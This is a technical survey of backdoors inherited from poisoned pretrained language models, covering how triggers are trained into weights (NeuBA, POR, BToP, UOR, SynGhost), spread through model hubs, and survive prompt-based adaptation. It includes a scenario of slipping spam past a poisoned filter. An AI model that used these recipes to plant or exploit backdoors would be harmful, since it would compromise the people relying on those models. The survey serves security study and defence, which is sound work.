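# Inherited backdoors in prompt-tuned and prefix-tuned language models

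## Poisoned pretrained models and the ways of adapting them by prompts

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text before anyone gives it a specific task. Training one is expensive, so most people download a finished model, called the backbone, and use a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to their own task, such as sorting film reviews or filtering spam. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker has trained into a model. The model works normally on ordinary text, but when the text contains a trigger, which may be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a writing style or a sentence structure, the output changes in a way the attacker prepared. An inherited backdoor is already in the backbone's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) when the user obtains the model.

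Until about 2020, the usual way to adapt a pretrained model was to retrain all its weights, which may also damage a backdoor hidden in them. Since then, researchers have developed several methods that steer the model with a prompt and leave most or all of its weights unchanged. Most experiments on how these methods affect an inherited backdoor date from 2022 to 2024 and used BERT, RoBERTa and early LLaMA models, which are small by 2026 standards.

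*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives an example that later work often repeats. One test sentence calls a film about a heinous man "lifeless", and the poisoned classifier put the probability of a positive review at 0.10%. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the probability to 100%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example with a small generative model. The model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito, but in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. A user testing the model would have to guess that phrase to find it.

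The recipe behind such models is ordinary training on a mixed dataset. In the notation of Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, the attacker looks for weights

$$\theta_P=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}\mathcal L(f(x;\theta),y)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\mathcal L(f(x\oplus\tau;\theta),y_t)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $\mathcal L$ measures its error, and $x\oplus\tau$ is an input with the trigger $\tau$ added. The first sum keeps normal behaviour intact. The second ties the trigger to the attacker's label $y_t$. This produces a task-specific backdoor, since the attacker needs to know which labels the task has. A task-agnostic backdoor ties the trigger to a chosen output vector instead (the target vector), so it can disturb tasks that the attacker never saw.

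### How a poisoned backbone reaches its user

According to Kurita and colleagues, an attacker can easily distribute poisoned weights by posing as a mirror site for a well-known model or by offering a version supposedly specialised for some field. Model hubs make both simple. When Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in *LMSanitator*, anyone could upload to the Hugging Face hub, which already held more than 60,000 models, too many for its maintainers to review one by one. The attacker also does not need to train a model from scratch. Wei and colleagues poisoned an existing RoBERTa-base model in under 25 minutes and the larger RoBERTa-large in under 70, on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

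In their scenario, the attacker uploads a poisoned model and advertises it as good at spam detection. A company downloads it, adapts it on its own clean emails and deploys it as a filter. The attacker sends the filter test messages to learn whether it contains the backdoor and which trigger gets spam through, then adds that trigger to real spam.

So the attacker controls the weights before release and the text of some inputs at the end. Everything between belongs to the user, who picks the task data, the method of adaptation and the words that stand for the classes. Kurita and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as

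$$\theta_P=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)),$$

where $\mathcal L_P$ is the error on triggered inputs and FT is whatever training the user later applies. The attacker has to anticipate FT without being able to touch it.

How well that works depends on what the attacker knows. Kurita and colleagues tested attackers who had the user's dataset and attackers who had only a substitute, such as IMDb film reviews in place of SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) applied both settings to methods that train few parameters in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Wei and colleagues assumed the least knowledge, with an attacker who doesn't know the task, the data or the design of the user's prompt. In all three studies the user's own data are clean. Some other attacks store the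 backdoor in the prompt itself, so they require the victim to install a prompt that the attacker trained.

### One film review through a blank

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the review "No reason to watch it." as its example. The model splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an output vector for each.

In full fine-tuning, the user adds a new classification head to the pretrained model. The head is a matrix $W_o$ with one row per class, and the class probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(W_o h)$, where $h$ is the output vector of a special token at the start of the text. RoBERTa-large has output vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a head with two classes, positive and negative, adds 2,048 randomly initialized parameters. Training updates the head and every weight of the backbone.

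The alternative is to turn the task into something the backbone already does. Models like BERT and RoBERTa learned during pretraining to fill in missing words. The user therefore wraps the review in a template:

> No reason to watch it. It was ____.

If "terrible" fits the blank better than "great", the review is negative. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) gave the two ingredients their formal definitions. A pattern (the template) turns any input into text with exactly one blank, and a verbalizer assigns each class its own word from the model's vocabulary. With $M(y)$ for the label word of class $y$, the prediction is

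$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_{M(y)}\cdot h_{\text{blank}})}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{M(y')}\cdot h_{\text{blank}})}.$$

Here $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the output vector at the blank, $w_v$ is the vector the pretrained model already uses to score the word $v$, and the sum runs over the classes. The method adds no new parameters.

In prompt-based fine-tuning, the user keeps this template and still updates all the backbone's weights, usually on a handful of examples. With 16 examples per class, Gao and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy on SST-2 using "great" and "terrible" as the label words, compared with 81.4% for full fine-tuning with a new head. When they swapped the two words, so that "terrible" stood for positive, accuracy was still 83.2%. The weights can evidently adjust to an odd choice of label words, with some loss of accuracy.

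### Prompts that are not words

The words of a template enter the model as embeddings, one vector per token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the requirement that these vectors belong to real words. If the input has $n$ tokens and each embedding has $e$ numbers, the review becomes a matrix $X_e\in\mathbb R^{n\times e}$. The soft prompt is a second matrix $P_e\in\mathbb R^{p\times e}$, and the model receives

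$$[P_e;X_e]\in\mathbb R^{(p+n)\times e}.$$

Prompt tuning trains only $P_e$, to raise the probability of the correct answer given this longer input. Lester and colleagues used T5, a Google model that treats every task as text generation, so it wrote out the class name and needed no new output layer. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers, roughly 0.0002% of the model's size. Their default of 100 vectors comes to about 0.004%.

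Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only at around 10 billion parameters and did much worse on models the size of BERT, which matters for the choice of models in the backdoor experiments. Li and Liang (2021) introduced prefix tuning for text generation in *Prefix-Tuning*. It adds trainable vectors at every layer of the network, not just at the input.

A language model of this kind consists of stacked layers with an attention step in each. For every token, attention compares a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can see, turns the comparisons into weights, and returns the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. Prefix tuning adds $l$ trained keys $P_k$ and $l$ trained values $P_v$ in every layer. In the notation of *Towards Adaptive Prefix Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023), attention becomes

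$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K',V')=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V',\qquad K'=[P_k;K],\quad V'=[P_v;V],$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The backbone still computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the text with its frozen weights. As *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) points out, the result for each query is an interpolation,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q,P_k,P_v),$$

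with $\lambda$ the share of attention that falls on the prefix. The prefix dilutes and shifts what the layer extracted from the text, and it leaves the weights that did the extracting alone. Li and Liang trained about 0.1% as many parameters as the backbone has, some 250,000 numbers for a task of describing data tables in words.

*P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) adapted the same idea to classification. It also put trained vectors at every layer of a frozen backbone, with 0.1% to 3% of the parameters. The main difference for an inherited backdoor is that it replaced the verbalizer with a new classification head. The choice hardly affected accuracy. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, the head scored 96.3% and label words 95.8%.

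In-context learning trains nothing. The user writes an optional instruction $I$ and a few solved examples in front of the new input $x$. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$x_{\text{query}}=\{I,\,s(x_1,l(y_1)),\dots,s(x_k,l(y_k)),\,x\},$$

where $s$ marks a worked example and $l$ puts its label into words. The model continues the text, and the continuation is the answer.

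| Method | What the user trains | What stays frozen | Trained share, relative to the backbone | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All backbone weights and a new head | Nothing | 100% | New classification head |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All backbone weights | Only the wording of the template and the label words | 100% | Label word in the blank |
| Prompt tuning | Soft prompt at the input | Whole backbone | About 0.0002% to 0.01% | Label word |
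| Prefix tuning | Keys and values at every layer | Whole backbone | About 0.1%; up to 3% in P-tuning v2 | Generated text; a new head in P-tuning v2 |
| In-context learning | Nothing | Whole backbone | 0% | Label word in the generated text |

### Catastrophic forgetting

The column on frozen weights matters because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. This is a drawback in a clean model, but in a poisoned one it may remove the backdoor.

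Kurita and colleagues showed when to expect it. Suppose the user takes one training step of size $\eta$ on the clean task error $\mathcal L_{FT}$. The error on the attacker's triggered inputs then changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_P(\theta_P)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal L_{FT}(\theta_P)+O(\eta^2).$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the attacker's error rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are nearly unrelated, the backdoor changes little. Attackers therefore favour rare words as triggers, such as "cf", which almost never occur in the user's data. The embeddings of these words receive gradients close to zero and hardly move.

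Models thus tend to forget backdoors under full fine-tuning, but not reliably. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes the model leak the system's confidential instructions. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task.

Wei and colleagues call the backdoor "immune to catastrophic forgetting" when the backbone is frozen, because its weights do not change. Zhao, Gan and their co-authors nevertheless apply the term to P-tuning v2, which they think is more prone to forgetting than P-tuning because it trains more parameters. The two claims are compatible if the first concerns the model's weights and the second its behaviour. A trained prefix cannot erase anything from frozen weights, but it can change the vectors they produce, and so it may still alter the answer to a triggered input.

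### Names that hide whether the backbone was frozen

Method names in this literature are unreliable, and "P-tuning" is the worst case. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *GPT Understands, Too* as a set of trainable vectors placed among the words of a template and linked by a small auxiliary network. They froze the language model in their tests of factual knowledge, but trained it together with the prompt in their tests on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

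Later papers differ on whether P-tuning also tunes the model. A widely used survey, *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), lists it among the methods that tune both prompt and model, while *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a method that keeps the model's weights frozen. Wei and colleagues use the name for the frozen version and include Lester and colleagues' method under it.

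The term "prompt-based" is just as ambiguous. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked models that users had adapted by prompt-based fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about a soft prompt on a frozen backbone. Even the meaning of "prefix tuning" varies. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) defines it as vectors prepended to the input, which appears to describe a soft prompt.

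The share of parameters trained usually shows whether an experiment froze the backbone, which is therefore the first thing to check. If the share is close to 100%, the backdoored weights themselves could change.

### What counts as a successful attack

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a competent attacker leaves it almost unchanged. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, but researchers disagree about what counts as success.

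In the older version, the attack succeeds if the input receives the attacker's chosen label. Kurita and colleagues called this the label flip rate and computed it only on inputs that do not belong to the target class $y_t$ anyway:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{target}}=\frac{\#\{x:\ y\neq y_t,\ f(x\oplus t)=y_t\}}{\#\{x:\ y\neq y_t\}}.$$

For models that write free text, the corresponding measure is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planned response, such as agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion about Peru.

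Studies of task-agnostic backdoors often use a looser version. The attacker there does not know the labels in advance and plants several triggers $t_1,\dots,t_K$ in the hope that they will land on different classes. Xu and colleagues planted six. They took the examples that the model classified correctly and counted a success if at least one trigger caused an error:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{\#\{x:\ f(x)=y,\ f(x\oplus t_k)\neq y\ \text{for some}\ k\}}{\#\{x:\ f(x)=y\}}.$$

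Wei and colleagues also tried each trigger in turn and accepted any wrong class.

The two measures can differ by as much as 100 percentage points. For example, a classifier might sort news into world, sports, business and technology, with one trigger that makes it label every article as sports and another that makes it label every article as business. At least one of these triggers causes each article to be misclassified, so the second measure is 100%. Neither trigger produces the label "world", so the first measure is zero for an attacker who needs that label.

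Both measures can be above zero even on an unpoisoned model, because classifiers make mistakes. Kurita and colleagues found a label flip rate of 4.2% on an unpoisoned SST-2 classifier. The baseline for the looser measure can be higher, since every extra trigger is another chance of an error. When Xu and colleagues inserted random three-word strings into the inputs of clean models, with three strings to choose from, between 4.0% and 21.0% of the correct predictions flipped, depending on the task.

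## How a trigger is tied to a fixed output inside the pretrained model

A task-specific attacker needs labelled examples and usually has to use proxy data in place of the user's own. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The attacker puts a temporary classification head on a clean backbone, trains both on the proxy task with some triggered examples mixed in, then removes the head and publishes the backbone. Removing the head also removes the step that assigns labels, but the backbone still maps triggered text to an output vector that the old head classified as, say, negative.

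A user with a similar task will probably train a head that treats this vector the same way. If the task is different, the result is unplanned. Zhang, Shen and their co-authors poisoned BERT so that it classified almost any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then froze the backbone and trained a new head to sort DBPedia texts into 14 subject categories. The new head assigned 99.88% of the triggered texts to "animal". They regard such side effects as a problem for the attacker, because a user may notice them. The side effects also make the two kinds of backdoor harder to distinguish, since even a trigger tied to a label can move unrelated texts towards one place in the output space.

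Retraining the whole model makes this kind of transfer less dependable. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, planted task-specific backdoors through SST-2 and found that most of them transferred poorly, even to the longer film reviews in IMDb. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, counted how many times a trigger must be inserted into a text to change the model's answer. With the attack of Kurita and colleagues, also trained on SST-2, one insertion was enough on SST-2, but it took an average of 6.27 on abusive tweets. Shen and colleagues' attack, which uses no labels, took 1.00 on SST-2 and 1.14 on the tweets.

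### A vector in place of a label

Label-free attacks fix the backbone's output vector for triggered text. If $f$ is the backbone and $g$ the classifier that the user puts on top, the prediction is $g(f(x))$, which depends on the text $x$ only through the vector $f(x)$. If the attacker can make $f(x\oplus t)=v_t$ for every text $x$, then every triggered text gets the same prediction, $g(v_t)$, whatever $g$ is. The attacker doesn't need to know the classes or how many there are, but cannot choose in advance which answer $v_t$ will produce, since that depends on the user's head or label words.

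Wei and colleagues write the general objective as

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\lambda_e\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal L_e\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,v_t\big)+\lambda_u\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal L_u\big(f(x;\theta)\big).$$

The effectiveness loss $\mathcal L_e$ measures how far the output for triggered text is from the target vector. The utility loss $\mathcal L_u$ measures how far the model has drifted from its normal behaviour on clean text, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between these losses. Neither loss uses task labels, so ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles is enough for training.

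The utility loss hides the attack and also keeps the model usable. Without it, a network could satisfy the effectiveness loss perfectly by returning $v_t$ for every text, but it would be useless for any task. Shen and colleagues note that clean text would also end up at the target vector if the utility loss were removed. The scheme has changed little since 2021, and *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still defines the threat by the same pair of losses.

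### NeuBA, POR and BToP

Three published attacks fill in this scheme differently. NeuBA, short for neuron-level backdoor attack, comes from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. It adds the backdoor loss to the loss of the original pretraining task:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{BD}+\mathcal L_{PT}.$$

BERT continues to fill in missing words in clean text while it learns to output a target vector for triggered text. The attack targets the vector that represents the whole input, which in BERT is the output at the special start token, CLS.

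POR, short for predefined output representation, is the attack of Shen and colleagues. It usually targets the start token as well, but it preserves normal behaviour by comparison with a frozen copy of the clean model. Let $T_i$ be the output of the poisoned model at token $i$, $T_i'$ the output of the frozen copy, and $\mathcal T$ the set of positions under attack. The losses for clean and triggered text are

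$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}=\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T_i'),\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{triggered}}=\sum_{i\notin\mathcal T}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T_i')+\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,v_t),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors. The set $\mathcal T$ can contain whatever the user's classifier is likely to use. When Shen and colleagues attacked the outputs of all tokens, a model that finds names in text fell from 98.47% accuracy on the names to zero.

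BToP (backdoor triggers on prompt-based learning), by Xu and colleagues, moves the target to the blank. The training text $\mathcal D'$ consists of ordinary sentences $x'$ in which one word $y$ is missing. With $K$ triggers $t^{(i)}$ and their target vectors $v^{(i)}$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_P+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac1{|\mathcal D'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in\mathcal D'}\big\lVert F_B(x',t^{(i)})-v^{(i)}\big\rVert_2 .$$

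$F_B(x',t^{(i)})$ is the poisoned model's output vector at the blank after the attacker has inserted the trigger, and $\mathcal L_P$ is the usual loss for predicting the missing word. The missing word $y$ matters only for $\mathcal L_P$, because the backdoor term requires the output to be $v^{(i)}$ whatever $y$ is.

| Attack | Position of the target vector | Distance | What keeps clean text normal |
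|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | Start token | Mean squared error | The original pretraining task |
| POR | Start token, or any other chosen tokens | Mean squared error | A frozen copy of the clean model |
| BToP | The blank | Euclidean distance | Predicting missing words |

The choice between squared error and plain distance probably matters little because both are smallest at the same point, though the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches the target and that of the plain distance does not.

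The position of the fixed output matters a great deal. NeuBA and POR suit full fine-tuning and P-tuning v2, where a new head takes its input from the start token. Label words instead get their scores from the output at the blank. POR in its usual form fits this setup poorly because its loss keeps every position except the start token at its normal value, even in triggered text. With BToP, each label word $w$ gets the score $w\cdot v^{(i)}$ for any triggered review, regardless of the review's other text.

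The attack still depends on the user's training leaving the vector at the blank roughly where the attacker put it. Xu and colleagues expected this to happen because prompt-based fine-tuning uses the same kind of task as pretraining and so should change the model little. When they plotted the vectors at the blank after fine-tuning, inputs with the trigger "cf" and inputs without it formed clearly separate groups, and the attack succeeded on nearly every input.

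Some task-agnostic attacks don't need a target vector. In *BadPre* (2021), as Du and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains the model to predict random words for the blanks in triggered text. This disrupts whatever task the user builds on the model, without steering it toward a particular answer.

### The shape of the poisoned output space

If the training works, one trigger should erase the differences between texts. Wei and colleagues checked this on a BERT-base model poisoned with POR. They took a single sentence from SST-2 and inserted either a trigger or one of 200 random other words. The versions with other words stayed close together, and the triggered versions landed far away. With $w_i$ and $w_j$ for ordinary words and dis for the distance between the model's output vectors,

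$$\mathrm{dis}(x\oplus w_i,\;x\oplus t)\gg \mathrm{dis}(x\oplus w_i,\;x\oplus w_j).$$

They then took 200 different sentences and added the same trigger to all of them. The original outputs were scattered, while the triggered ones gathered at practically one point:

$$\mathrm{dis}(x_i\oplus t,\;x_j\oplus t)\ll \mathrm{dis}(x_i,\;x_j).$$

Zhao, Zhao and their co-authors also used BERT and measured both effects with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

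| Pairs of texts | Clean BERT | Poisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two triggered texts | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| A clean text and a triggered text | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Like any other odd word, the trigger barely changes the clean model's output, but it rotates the poisoned model's output vector by about 85 degrees and makes the outputs for triggered texts almost indistinguishable from one another. Outputs for clean texts stay about as similar to each other as they were before poisoning, which is why ordinary accuracy tests reveal little.

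Wei and colleagues found that the output of a poisoned RoBERTa-base model matched the attacker's target vector in the signs of its values but not in their size. The attack still works as long as the output stays on the same side of the user's decision boundary.

### Why attackers plant several triggers

A trigger tied to one target vector produces only one label, which may not be the one the attacker wants. An attacker who wants spam to pass a filter gains nothing from a trigger that makes every email look like spam. The attacker also cannot predict the label, because the user's classification head starts with random weights. When Zhang, Xiao and their co-authors fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT with five random seeds, the same trigger led to different labels.

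Attackers therefore plant several triggers with target vectors that are far apart. For two classes, opposite vectors are the natural choice. Let $\Delta w$ be the difference between the head's weights for the two classes and $\Delta b$ the difference between its constant terms. The head picks its class by the sign of

$$\Delta w\cdot v+\Delta b .$$

Replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses the first part and leaves $\Delta b$ unchanged. If $\Delta b$ is smaller in magnitude than the first part, the total changes sign, and the attacker has one trigger for each class. Shen and colleagues chose $-v$ by essentially this argument.

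With more than two classes, a single pair of opposite vectors is not enough. Orthogonal vectors (vectors at right angles) help because a head's response to one does not determine its response to another. Xu and colleagues got both opposite and orthogonal vectors by repeating patterns of four signs, two plus and two minus. The six possible patterns form three pairs of opposites, and vectors from different pairs are orthogonal.

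Shen and colleagues tested how much the arrangement of the output vectors matters. In POR-1, the vectors change step by step from all minus ones to all plus ones. With nine triggers, neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and only the first and last are opposites. POR-2 divides the vector into three blocks and uses all eight combinations of signs, so every vector has an opposite and the closest ones have a similarity of 0.33. On AG News, which has four classes, POR-1 triggers reached 75% of the classes on average and POR-2 triggers reached 95%. On a YouTube dataset with nine classes, the figures were 45.6% and 67.8%, and roughly doubling the number of triggers raised these to 58% and 82%.

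A trigger can work every time and still be of little use. On a Twitter dataset, Du and colleagues found that three POR-2 triggers all produced the same label on 100% of the inputs.

NeuBA is the clearest case of results that depend on how an attack is scored. Zhang, Xiao and their co-authors reported success rates above 90% for every label they attacked in their language tasks, but they took the best result for each label across random seeds. Shen and colleagues tested the poisoned model that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face and found an average success rate of 31.0% over its six triggers, with one trigger at 98.7%. Du and colleagues tested NeuBA on SST-2 and found a rate of 11.9%, hardly more than the 9.6% of a clean model. Both later teams were promoting rival attacks, but the size of the gap suggests that NeuBA is much less reliable than its original figures imply.

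### Target vectors that training chooses

Vectors set by hand may be far apart and still miss classes, because the regions that a user's head assigns to each class need not be evenly arranged. In UOR, Du and colleagues let training find the vectors. They treat clean text as one group and the texts with each trigger as further groups, and use a contrastive loss, which pulls members of a group together and pushes different groups apart:

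$$\mathcal L_p=-\,\mathbb E_{i}\;\mathbb E_{p\in\mathcal P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the output vector of text $i$, $\mathcal P(i)$ is the set of other texts in its group, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the groups. A utility loss again keeps outputs on clean text close to those of a clean model. Each trigger's target vector emerges during training rather than being specified in advance, because the loss makes the texts containing that trigger cluster together, away from all the others.

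Du and colleagues scored each attack by taking the success rate of the best trigger for each class, counting zero where no trigger led to that class, and averaging over the classes. With six triggers on AG News, POR-2 scored 75% and UOR 100%. Scores were lower on DBPedia, where 15 triggers had to cover 14 classes. POR-2 scored 33.9% and UOR 52.9%, or 74.7% when an automatic search also chose the trigger words. Spreading the triggers' outputs evenly before adaptation does not guarantee that they stay evenly spread afterwards. Under prompt tuning, the version with searched triggers did worse than plain UOR on DBPedia and on SST-5, a five-class version of the film-review task.

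### Triggers made of sentence structure

All the attacks so far insert words, usually rare ones, on the theory that the user's training won't affect them. The evidence is mixed. Zhang, Xiao and their co-authors found that triggers were much less effective when they also occurred in the user's data, with success rates below 20% on Enron emails. Yet when Shen and colleagues used "the" as a trigger, it survived fine-tuning on product reviews and needed 1.72 insertions on average, while "bad" needed 14.8. A word's relevance to the task may matter more than how common it is.

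Another weakness of rare words is that they look out of place. The *SynGhost* attack (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024), first known as Syntactic Ghost, uses sentence structures as triggers instead. One of its five triggers is a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, such as one beginning with "when". A paraphrasing model rewrites ordinary text into that structure and keeps roughly the same meaning, so there is no odd word to find.

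The objective is the sum of three equally weighted losses. $\mathcal L_c$ keeps clean outputs close to those of a frozen copy of the model, called the sentinel model, and $\mathcal L_p$ is a contrastive loss like the one in UOR. The new loss is $\mathcal L_a$. Syntactic triggers are harder to separate than a word like "cf", because every sentence has some structure and structure is mixed up with meaning and style. $\mathcal L_a$ therefore uses two small auxiliary classifiers, attached to the layers of BERT that represent syntax best. One predicts which structure a sentence has, and the other predicts whether the sentence is triggered. Training the model to reduce their errors makes the structures easier to tell apart in its internal representations. In a test on IMDb, adding $\mathcal L_a$ raised the attack success rate by 74 percentage points.

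SynGhost reached a success rate of at least 80% on all 17 tasks in the main comparison. POR did so on 65% of them, BadPre on 35% and NeuBA on 18%. SynGhost's triggers are invisible, but most users would notice its effect on QNLI, a task of matching questions with answers, where clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 65.0%. The rival attacks also lost 13 to 17 points there, and the authors attribute the drop to the small number of parameters trained on the user's side. With more training capacity, the drop shrank to about one point. Ordinary writers also begin sentences with "when", so accidental activation seems more likely than with a rare word. The experiments covered only classification, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

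### The route through the layers

Shen and colleagues also looked for where the trigger takes effect in the network by swapping parts between a clean BERT and a poisoned one. A model with clean word embeddings and poisoned attention layers gave the same output for triggered text as the fully poisoned model, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. A model with poisoned embeddings and clean attention layers behaved like a clean one. The backdoor therefore sits in the attention layers rather than in the trigger word's embedding. Kurita and colleagues, by contrast, had replaced the embeddings of their triggers directly, which makes the tampering easier to spot.

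The attention weights partly show how the trigger produces the target vector. BERT splits the trigger "uw" into the tokens "u" and "w". In the first three layers, "u" attends to "w". From the seventh layer on, the start token attends strongly to "u", which it barely does in a clean model. Inserting "u" alone, even repeatedly, never produced the target vector. So the early layers seem to combine the trigger's tokens, and the later ones seem to pass the result to the start token, whose position the classifier will use.

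*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds a similar sequence in a larger, generative model, Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the tokens, in order, into a signal at the last position of the text. The signal then passes through the middle layers and changes the language only near the output. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the ten heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language, and the overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads. They conclude that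 the trigger uses components the model already has rather than forming separate ones.

These backdoors have no artificial target vector, since the model already produces French. That may be why they stand out less inside the network. Simple classifiers that identify the language from Gaperon-8B's internal vectors still labelled the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. The wide gap between clean and triggered text in BERT may therefore occur only in attacks that force the output to a point ordinary text never reaches.

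## How label words decide which answer the trigger produces

A target vector makes the model give the same answer to every triggered text, but the user's label words or new classification head determine which answer.

### One target vector and two pairs of label words

Suppose that output vectors have only four numbers and that the target vector is $v=(1,1,-1,-1)$. Xu and colleagues used this pattern in BToP, which fixes the output at the blank, and repeated it 256 times to fill RoBERTa-large's 1,024 numbers. A label word's score is the product of its own vector with $v$. For "good", this is

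$$0.5\cdot 1+0.4\cdot 1+(-0.1)(-1)+0.2\,(-1)=0.8.$$

| Label word | Class | Word vector | Score with $v$ | Score with $-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | (0.5, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| bad | negative | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| great | positive | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| terrible | negative | (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Two users download the same model, and the attacker uses the same trigger on both. The user who chose "good" and "bad" as label words gets "positive" for every triggered review, with a probability of 83%, while the user who chose "great" and "terrible" gets "negative", with a probability of 62%. The word vectors in this example are invented. In a real model, "good" and "great" have fairly similar vectors, so choosing a synonym should change the answer less often than it does here.

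The pairs also differ in how much error they tolerate. Wei and colleagues found that a poisoned model's output matches the signs of the target vector's values but not their sizes. Subtracting the vector for "bad" from the one for "good" gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.4, −0.2), which has the same signs as $v$, so any output with those signs produces "positive". The difference between "great" and "terrible" is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0), which matches the sign of $v$ only in the second place. An output of (0.2, 1.5, −0.1, −1) has the same signs as $v$ but gives "great" a score of 0.18 and "terrible" 0.10, so the answer changes from "negative" to "positive".

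With the opposite target vector, every score changes sign, so the class that had the lowest score now has the highest, much as it does with a classification head. In BERT and RoBERTa, this reversal is likely but not guaranteed, because they add a constant to each word's score and pass the output vector through a small nonlinear layer before scoring.

The argument fails with a third class. Suppose the user adds "okay" as the label word for neutral reviews, with the vector (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). It scores 0.1 with $v$ and −0.1 with $-v$, both between the scores of "good" and "bad", so neither trigger can produce "neutral". Of the six patterns that Xu and colleagues planted, two would produce "positive" here, three would produce "negative", and only (1, −1, 1, −1) would produce "neutral".

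### Covering many classes

Du and colleagues measured how often this problem occurs in practice. They count a class as covered if at least one trigger produces it with a success rate of 90% or more. A useful comparison is pure chance. If each of $K$ triggers landed on one of $C$ classes at random, the expected share of classes covered would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac1C\right)^{K}.$$

The table compares this with their results for BERT after full fine-tuning. Yelp contains reviews with one to five stars, and Yahoo contains questions on ten subjects.

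| Task | Classes | Triggers | Chance | POR-2 | UOR | UOR with searched triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 6 | 82% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 6 | 74% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Yelp | 5 | 6 | 74% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Yahoo | 10 | 15 | 79% | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 15 | 67% | 21% | 50% | 64% |

POR-2, whose vectors were designed to be far apart, does worse than chance on all five tasks. Even the best version of UOR does worse than chance on the two tasks with the most classes. The comparison is a little harsh because it doesn't count a trigger that produces the right class but works only 80% of the time. On Yahoo, the average POR-2 trigger succeeded on just 36.7% of texts. Still, several triggers clearly often produce the same class, while other classes have no trigger.

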